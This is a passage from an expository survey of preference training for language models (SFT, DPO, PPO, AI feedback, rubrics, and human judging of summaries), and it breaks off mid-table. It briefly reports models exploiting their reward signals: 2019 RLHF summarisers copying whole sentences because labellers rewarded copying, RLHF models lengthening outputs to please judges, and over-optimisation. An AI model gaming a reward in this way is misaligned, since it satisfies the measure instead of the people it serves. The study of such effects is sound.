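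Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the claim that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and following instructions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, raising it from 30% to about 48%. The next tenfold increase would raise it to about 75%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the law must eventually fail, but it held up to about 10,000 examples, the most tested.

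Among the wrong answers, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors continued to fall. A Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The same base model solved 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it chose the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on multi-step factual questions, so win rates are not always misleading, but they can hide a large difference in ability.

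Tuning also affected how well a model used facts it was given. Raghavendra and colleagues put recent news items in the prompt and asked questions that required one further step of reasoning. The base model answered 34% correctly, a LIMA-trained model 48%, and a model trained on multi-step questions about older facts 71%. None of the models had seen the news before, so tuning on the right kind of example had improved the use of supplied text, a skill summarisers also need.

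Because all of this training was SFT, it doesn't show that a developer needs comparisons. It does show that a developer may need many examples suited to the task, which undermines the claim that 1,000 general ones are enough.

### How much information tuning adds

By 2024 the two sides were partly arguing about the meaning of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

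$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. In words, this is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model's help. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a very short program is enough, the model must already have contained most of what the task requires.

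Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked. Before adaptation, the base models they tested solved 2.6% to 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo 3 32B, an openly documented model, to 72.2%. A program the size of an image file raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little to the score.

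Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the power-law objection by making the target score part of their definition. A few hundred bytes may give access to most of a model's ability in mathematics, while the last few points may require far more information. But they do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial. Their measure replaces the disagreement over whether tuning is superficial with a curve showing how much each extra bit improves performance.

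They also measured what a developer's full post-training adds. As a base model, Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes of adaptation to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training also raised the best score that SmolLM3, a smaller model, could reach from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing performance easier to obtain. The developers of both models had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which may explain part of both effects.

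A short program can still be hard to find. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program and ignore the data and computing used to find it. Preference training could therefore add very little information to a model and still be the most practical way to find that information.

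In the preprint *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's ability to produce a good answer is different from producing it reliably. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained small controllers, with between 256 and 16,384 parameters, to adjust its internal activity as it writes. The results were competitive with DPO on three tasks, including summarising Reddit posts, which shows how small the change can be. But the controllers still learned from preference pairs, and the models had already had SFT or instruction tuning.

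A change of style can also be worth training for. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert objects to treating style as trivial, because the way a writer presents information is part of its value to readers. He compares answers to a question about RLHF from two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and then DPO. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version gave similar information at greater length, with a numbered list and headings for applications and challenges. This is only one example, but both versions share a base model and the SFT stage, so the difference comes from preference training. The change is in style, as the hypothesis predicts.

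### Borrowed preferences

Many models described as trained only on examples have learned from preferences indirectly. When a preference-trained chatbot writes the example answers, they reflect the choices of the people who labelled its comparisons. A new model can then learn the style those people favoured through ordinary SFT, without its developer collecting any comparisons. Most of the SFT examples for Tülu 3 came from other language models, and the 4,000 examples that Zhao and colleagues used came from a method that relied on GPT-4-Turbo.

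URIAL relies on borrowed preferences in the same way, though it involves no training. Lin and colleagues modelled the style of their examples on ChatGPT and adapted their general instructions from those for Llama-2-chat. They noticed that ChatGPT often answers in lists and suggested that it had learned this from a reward model trained on human feedback. The URIAL prompt gives a base model a format to follow that people had already chosen for another system.

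Gudibande and colleagues also found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT pick up its caution. Their imitators produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The researchers concluded that a developer with a strong base model could use imitation to avoid paying for expensive fine-tuning data. That developer doesn't need preference training, but somebody still had to do it for the model being copied, and the copy will tend to have that model's faults.

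LIMA is a better test because people wrote its training answers, but it still relied on human preferences. Most of its Stack Exchange answers were the top answer to a question and had a vote score of at least 10. The researchers also chose which saved version of the model to use by reading answers to 50 prompts, because the usual measure of how well a model predicts text did not identify the version that wrote best. These judgements of quality involved far less labelling than RLHF.

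Recent base models may have learned such preferences before any tuning. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues collected about 50,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from a single website where users shared them, and about 27,000 more of its answers from a public dataset. Developers who train a base model on later web text may include similar material. The model could then answer like an assistant partly because it was trained on assistants' answers, and a short prompt would be enough to bring out that style.

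This makes a prompted base model's good score hard to interpret. Mistral-7B-v0.2's score of 6.61 without examples might reflect the many questions and answers people have written online, or text from ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues did not try to separate the two. GPT-3 is a better control because OpenAI trained it before ChatGPT existed, but it is much weaker than current models. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 publish their training data, so researchers could remove chatbot answers from it, train a new base model and measure how much more tuning it needs.

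## The view that preferences are needed, but not reinforcement learning or paid labellers

Some researchers accept that a model can learn things from comparisons that it can't learn from example answers, but think RLHF is a needlessly expensive way to use those comparisons. They claim that developers can train on comparisons without reinforcement learning, and that a language model can make the comparisons instead of paid labellers. These claims need separate evidence, because a developer can drop either reinforcement learning or paid labellers and keep the other.

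### How DPO avoids reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as RLHF. For a prompt $x$, it is the average reward of the model's outputs minus a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, usually the SFT model. PPO works towards the maximum by trial and error, but there is an exact formula for the model that reaches it:

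$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, multiplies each of the SFT model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible output, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other model does as well.

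Suppose a post has only three possible summaries. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying each probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, which add up to 3.78. Dividing by this total gives the best model's probabilities: 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

Nobody can do this sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible outputs of 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by rearranging the formula to give the reward in terms of the best model:

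$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both outputs in a comparison and cancels. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio is −0.33 for the first summary and 0.67 for the second. The difference is 1, which is also the difference between their rewards.

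Substituting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is a classification loss like the one for training a reward model, except that the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. A developer can minimise it on a stored set of comparisons without generating new text.

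For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the SFT model gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. Training starts from the SFT model, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are zero. The predicted chance that a labeller picks the chosen summary is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the chosen summary's log-probability by 4, to −38, and lowers the rejected one's by 6, to −46, the difference inside the formula becomes $0.1 \times (4+6) = 1$. The predicted chance rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31.

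The correction also shrinks as the prediction improves. Its strength is proportional to the predicted chance of the wrong choice, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two summaries' log-probabilities. If these had fallen to −45 and −53 instead, the loss would still be 0.31, although the chosen summary would be about 20 times less probable than before training. The lost probability would have gone to outputs that no labeller had compared.

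### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries, using OpenAI's 2020 comparisons and GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the references 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

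The dialogue test had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available one but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than its base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute, and DPO did as well or better. PPO may also have been weak on summaries, because people preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time. These results show that DPO can beat an ordinary attempt at PPO, which matters to a small team, but not that it beats PPO at its best.

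Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that DPO has a flaw that better tuning cannot remove. In their example, the starting model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only recorded preference is for the first over the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second output has zero probability, so the trained model could give 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the third, which nobody has judged. PPO could not do this, because the KL penalty rules out any output that the starting model never produces.

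The example is extreme, because real language models give every output some probability, but Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on comparisons that put safety first. Its answers were safe 99.5% of the time after PPO but 55.4% after DPO. The answers in the dataset differed from those the model tended to write. Training the model first on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, although these answers were less helpful than PPO's.

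On general dialogue the gap was smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. The largest differences were in competitive programming. On one set of problems, a model trained with SFT solved 15.2%, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO reduced it to zero, and the model produced many meaningless snippets of code. PPO's reward for programming came from running tests, so the result shows the value of reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward rather than with human preferences.

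PPO needed careful tuning to achieve these results. On another set of programming problems, PPO with its initial settings cut the success rate on the easiest level from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised it to 44.4% by rescaling the training signal, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model used in the KL penalty.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to the same starting model, an SFT version of Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters, using the same preference comparisons. The starting model averaged 56.8 across tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

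| Source of comparisons | Who or what judged | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website users, by voting | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human labellers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better with every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest gains were in coding and safety, but it was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Most of that deficit came from one dataset, Nectar. With UltraFeedback, PPO was ahead on truthfulness too.

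The choice of comparisons mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average varied by more than six points between these datasets, while switching to PPO never added more than 1.2. The best DPO result used comparisons made by language models and gained 4.2 points over SFT, which directly supports the view that developers need neither reinforcement learning nor paid labellers. PPO with a much larger reward model reached 62.8, so DPO achieved most of the available improvement without reinforcement learning.

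### Stored outputs and fresh ones

PPO trains online, on text the model has just written, while DPO usually trains offline, on a stored set of outputs that often come from other models. Researchers who compare PPO with DPO are therefore usually comparing different data as well as different algorithms.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters where the outputs used in training come from. They used a close relative of the DPO loss throughout and changed only the source of the outputs. One version used a stored dataset, while in the other the model wrote new outputs as it trained, and a preference model fitted to the same dataset labelled them. They compared models that had moved equally far from the SFT model, measured by KL divergence. Fresh outputs gave better results on all four datasets,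 with the largest advantages in summarising and helpful dialogue. Both versions eventually showed over-optimisation.

Neither the range nor the quality of the stored outputs convincingly explained the gap, and using larger language models did not remove it. Models trained on stored outputs were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but they wrote worse answers. One remedy that worked was to store outputs similar to those the SFT model would write. A language model judged the results, and Tang and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time.

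Fresh outputs contain no new information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues proved that preference training with and without reinforcement learning should give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same preferences and training finds the best solution for each.

They then tested the prediction on Reddit summaries. They trained a language model with DPO and fitted a separate reward model to the same comparisons. The language model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for another round of DPO. This round improved the model without any new human labels. When they repeated the experiment with smaller shares of the dataset, training on fresh outputs kept an advantage of 10 to 12 points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o.

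Several explanations failed. Fresh outputs did not help simply by making training easier, because more of them should then have helped more, and nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result. A wider variety of data did not explain the reward model's success either, because the extra round still helped when every comparison came from one model's outputs.

Swamy and colleagues were left with the explanation that judging is easier than writing. Checking a route through a maze, for example, only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model only has to judge a finished summary, while DPO has to encode that judgement in the probability of every token. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as larger ones, which suggests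 that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

If this explanation is right, fresh outputs should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create such cases. First they limited summaries to two words, which made writing one hardly more difficult than judging it. The extra round added at most about one percentage point. Next they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference to score a summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The extra round added nothing. Both results fit the explanation, though all the experiments concerned summaries and used fairly small models.

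These experiments support fitting a reward model and training on fresh outputs, but they don't show that a developer needs PPO, because Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss in every round. Whether their procedure counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. In programming, DPO did worse than SFT even when Xu and colleagues ran it on their model's own programs, labelled by almost perfect tests.

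Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) questioned whether the fresh text is necessary. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, they confirmed that repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round on stored data. But they attributed much of the advantage to the separate preference model, which was more accurate on new answers than a DPO-trained model's probabilities were. They therefore trained a preference model and used its predictions as softer labels for the stored pairs.

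If the preference model predicts that 70% of people would choose one answer over another, the ordinary DPO loss still treats that answer as the certain winner. The loss keeps falling as the difference in reward between the two answers grows. With a target of 70%, the loss is lowest when that difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and rises beyond that. Zhang and colleagues mix the two kinds of label in case the preference model is wrong. They report results comparable to repeated DPO with about 42% less training time. Their controlled experiments used models with at most 2.8 billion parameters and a reward model in place of human judges.

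Large developers such as DeepSeek still use reinforcement learning, although partly for mathematics and coding, where the case for it is strongest. For tone and helpfulness, the experiments suggest that a good preference model and suitable data matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### How a language model replaces the labeller

AI feedback changes only one part of preference training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one output to another with the probability that a language model does. The method works if the two probabilities are close enough and the remaining differences don't grow during training.

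Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, had a model use them to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and trained the model on the rewritten answers by SFT. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. The researchers trained a reward model for reinforcement learning on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. Because they mixed the two kinds of label, the project could not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones.

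Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Their AI labeller was the largest version of PaLM 2, which had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. It received instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries, and explained in writing which summary was better. The researchers then measured the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as its final answer.

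The order of the summaries affected the choice, so the researchers gave the labeller each pair twice, once in each order. If it gave summary A a 70% chance when A came first and 50% when A came second, the label was the average, 60%. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on OpenAI's human labels, then used each to train a small version of PaLM 2. Human evaluators judged the results.

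| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The figures are win rates for the first method named in each row. The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. Both produced longer summaries than SFT, which may have influenced the evaluators, but both still beat SFT after Lee and colleagues adjusted for length. In a separate test, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone.

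The labeller did not have to be a stronger model. When the small PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, the resulting summariser still beat SFT 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried using the small model's ratings directly as the reward. The model rated each output from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If it gave 7 and 8 a 50% chance each, for instance, the score was 7.5 before rescaling. Models trained this way beat SFT 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. In the dialogue test, the same model was both the judge and the starting point for training, so it improved using its own judgements, which fits the argument that judging is easier than writing.

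Ivison and colleagues found that training on AI comparisons could also produce better models than training on human comparisons, at least with the public datasets of 2024. Training with DPO on all 158,530 human comparisons in HH-RLHF gave an average score of 58.1, while 60,908 AI-labelled examples from UltraFeedback gave 61.0. For UltraFeedback, an AI rated qualities such as helpfulness separately, and averaging those ratings worked better than asking for one overall rating. Training on HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset that also has separate ratings, gave 58.0 with only 9,270 examples. So some of UltraFeedback's advantage probably comes from rating qualities separately rather than from using an AI to rate them.

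The AlpacaFarm dataset has one version labelled by GPT-4 and another labelled by people, which allows a closer comparison. DPO averaged 56.9 with GPT-4's labels and 56.2 with the human ones, but the GPT-4 version had twice as many examples. Some of the instruction-following tests also used a language model as the judge, which could favour models trained on similar judgements.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. This makes AI feedback attractive even where it is slightly worse.

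### Rubrics

Developers have since extended AI feedback from choosing between two outputs to marking one output against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Lambert's textbook describes rubric-based rewards as a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks without verifiable answers. A language model checks each criterion, and a weighted total becomes the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

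Here $s_k$ is the mark for criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose a rubric for summarising a Reddit post gives 4 points for making only claims found in the post, 3 for stating the decision the post's writer needs help with, 2 for clarity and 1 for keeping to 40 words. A summary that meets every criterion except the first gets 6 out of 10.

A rubric makes the standard easier to inspect than a set of comparisons does. If summaries are accurate but leave out the writer's problem, a developer can raise the weight of the second criterion without collecting new labels. But somebody has to choose the criteria and weights, and Stiennon and colleagues could not give their labellers fixed rules for weighing one quality of a summary against another. With the weights above, accuracy can make up for any lack of clarity. The reward also ignores any quality the rubric leaves out, so training may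 produce summaries that meet every criterion but that nobody would choose.

### Where human judgement remains, and what AI judges get wrong

People are still involved when AI replaces paid labellers. In Constitutional AI, people wrote the principles. Lee and colleagues wrote instructions for their AI labeller, basing one version on those given to human raters. They chose among prompts by measuring how often the resulting labels agreed with human ones, on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, and had people judge the finished models. They needed those human judgements to know that AI feedback worked.

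Many AI judges have been through preference training, so some of their preferences come from earlier labellers. They also have biases of their own. The order of the options affects their choices, especially in smaller models, and Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over PPO's 47% of the time, while people chose it 58% of the time. Adding a request to consider conciseness raised GPT-4's figure to 54%, so a small change of wording reversed which method it rated better.

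Yet by the usual measure GPT-4 was as reliable as a person. With the simple prompt, it agreed with human judgements in this comparison 70% of the time, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. A judge can agree with people this often and still be biased in one direction. If labellers choose at random between long and short summaries of equal quality, the reward model learns nothing about length. But if an AI judge picks the longer summary 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that summary an extra reward of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and preference training will make the summaries longer.

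Human labellers have consistent biases too, and a developer can correct some of those more easily in an AI judge, by reversing the order of every pair or editing the prompt. A judge that can't recognise an error is harder to correct. When Raghavendra and colleagues compared two models on school mathematics, GPT-4o strongly preferred the one that solved far fewer problems, and more labels from it would only repeat such a mistake. Recent research combines large numbers of AI labels with a small set of high-quality human ones. *A Statistical Perspective* describes 2026 work of this kind with mathematical guarantees for recovering human preferences from the mixture.

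AI feedback therefore works best where people can state a standard and a model can apply it consistently. That may be why AI feedback did so well on harmlessness. Human labels can be a poor guide to harmlessness. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on votes that Chatbot Arena volunteers cast in 2024, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

### Why checkable answers are not enough

A verifiable reward needs no human or AI judge. In the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise. The readability of the code did not affect the reward.

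In the formula behind DPO, the best model under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. All correct answers get the same reward, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. If the SFT model is three times as likely to give a curt correct answer as a clear and friendly one, the ideal model after training will be too. Training makes correct answers more common but doesn't favour the friendlier ones. In practice the style may still change, but the reward doesn't steer it towards what users would like.

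Relevance is also hard to check. If a user asks whether a shop is open on Sunday, a chatbot could correctly give the shop's hours for the whole week, along with its history. Every statement would pass an accuracy test, even though the user only wanted a yes or no.

A summary such as "Someone asked a forum for advice about a relationship" could pass checks for length and accuracy and still be useless to a reader. To penalise it, the developer needs a list of the points a good summary should contain. Choosing those points is most of the work of judging a summary, and people will disagree about which to include.

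A developer could instead check a summary against a known reference, as ROUGE does, but Stiennon and colleagues found ROUGE a poor guide to which summary people prefer.

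## Do people prefer summaries from preference-trained models?

In most experiments where people judged the summaries, they preferred those from preference-trained models to those from models trained by imitation. But the imitation-trained models had usually learned from poor examples, which could explain the results as much as the preference training does. OpenAI addressed this in an experiment on book passages, where the same trained labellers supplied both the example summaries and the comparisons used for preference training.

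### Summaries of Reddit posts

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's 2020 project. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would affect the results less. Besides the supervised models, they trained RLHF models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 64,832 comparisons.

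In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The larger supervised model's summary included that he was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier, and his question about what to bring and do. The summary from the RLHF model of the same size left out how they met but included that it was his first date, that they would cycle and that he was nervous. In his own summary, the man called himself "terrified", though in the post he says only that he is nervous and a bit scared.

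In the main test, labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. They preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time and the larger RLHF model's about 70% of the time. They preferred a supervised model's summaries only 43% of the time, though it had ten times as many parameters as the smaller RLHF model. Lee and colleagues at Google later got a similar result with a different base model.

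Length explains part of the difference. The RLHF models had learned to write close to the upper limit, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. To estimate what would happen at equal lengths, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability $P$ that a labeller prefers a summary by model A to one by model B:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_A - a_B + c\,\log\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the quality of the two models, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons with summaries 20% longer than its rival's, and $c$ is 1.25. The left side is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and the length term is $1.25 \times \ln 1.2$, or about 0.23. The remaining 0.62 corresponds to a win rate of 65% if the lengths were equal.

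With this correction, the larger RLHF model's win rate fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The correction assumes that extra words help every model equally, but the RLHF model was also ahead when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. The larger RLHF model got a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users' own summaries.

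The judges were the project's own labellers, which favours a model trained to please them. To check their judgement, the researchers made some of the same comparisons themselves and agreed with the labellers 73% of the time, as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

The advantage also carried over to news. Labellers rated summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, including some by models that had learned to summarise only from Reddit. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters except T5, a Google model with 11 billion.

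| Source of summary | Average quality (1–7) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| SFT and RLHF on Reddit summaries | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news summaries | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

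SFT on Reddit summaries left the model slightly worse at summarising news articles than a base model with a good prompt. Adding RLHF brought it close to a model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. Among the RLHF model's summaries, quality rose by 0.87 points for every extra 100 characters, so it would probably have scored higher if it had written more. However, the article's first three sentences, used as a summary, got the highest rating.

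### Why labellers rewarded copying in 2019

OpenAI's previous attempt had produced much less useful summarisers, even though their win rates were much higher. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on 60,000 human judgements. For each judgement, a labeller picked the best of four summaries. Labellers preferred the model's summary to the human-written reference for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

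The model achieved this mainly by copying. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It was selective, reusing the first three words of a Reddit post in 28.3% of its summaries but in only 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". The base model avoided these openings too, so the model may not have learned this from human feedback. When labellers compared the model with a program that always copied the first three sentences, they preferred the program 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

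Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and counted how many made only claims found in the source.

| Training | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF alone | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The two models trained on reference summaries paraphrased more, but they often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one. A model that copies whole sentences rarely gets a fact wrong, so labellers had a good reason to prefer the copies. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but their instructions did not mention copying.

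Accuracy does not fully explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, because this is much faster than checking every claim. Researchers and labellers also applied different standards. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46%. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

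Poor labelling was hard to catch because the labellers judged new outputs while the model was still training, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times during that period. By the time anyone identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after training had finished.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting labels during training and gathered them in large batches instead. New labellers practised on pairs the researchers had already judged, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a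 shared pool, which helped the researchers spot disagreements. The researchers dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

After these changes, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). That is a more meaningful improvement on 2019 than the higher percentages, which are partly due to choosing between only two summaries, where a guess is right half the time.

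The new models did not go back to wholesale copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured what share of the adjacent word pairs in a summary also appeared in the post in the same order. For the larger models, the overlap fell from 48.9% after SFT alone to 46.0% after RLHF. For the smaller ones, it rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%.

Better labelling may not explain all of the improvement, because the 2020 models were also larger and learned from example summaries before RLHF. In the 2019 experiment, starting from an SFT model had already cut the copying of whole sentences to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. But the labellers preferred the model that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit, so SFT alone had not corrected what they were rewarding.

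High agreement between labellers does not always make data more useful. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 project. The set with the least agreement gave the least accurate reward model, but the most accurate came from a set that mixed easy and difficult choices, not from the set with the most agreement. When tested against expert ratings of news summaries, the high-agreement reward model was best at recognising factual consistency, while the mixed one was best at recognising coherence and relevance. A developer who keeps only the clearest comparisons may therefore get a summariser that is careful with facts but poor at choosing what to include.

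### Comparisons against more examples

The 2020 project did not test RLHF against training on an equal supply of good examples because of the cost. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran a version of that test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, using short passages from books, mostly fiction. The same trained labellers wrote the example summaries and compared the models' outputs.

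The researchers fine-tuned versions of a six-billion-parameter model on a quarter, half or all of the examples. They then gave the first two versions one round of RLHF, using about as many comparisons as the examples each had been trained on, so they could compare the two methods with the same number of labels.

| Total labels | SFT alone | SFT and RLHF | Result |
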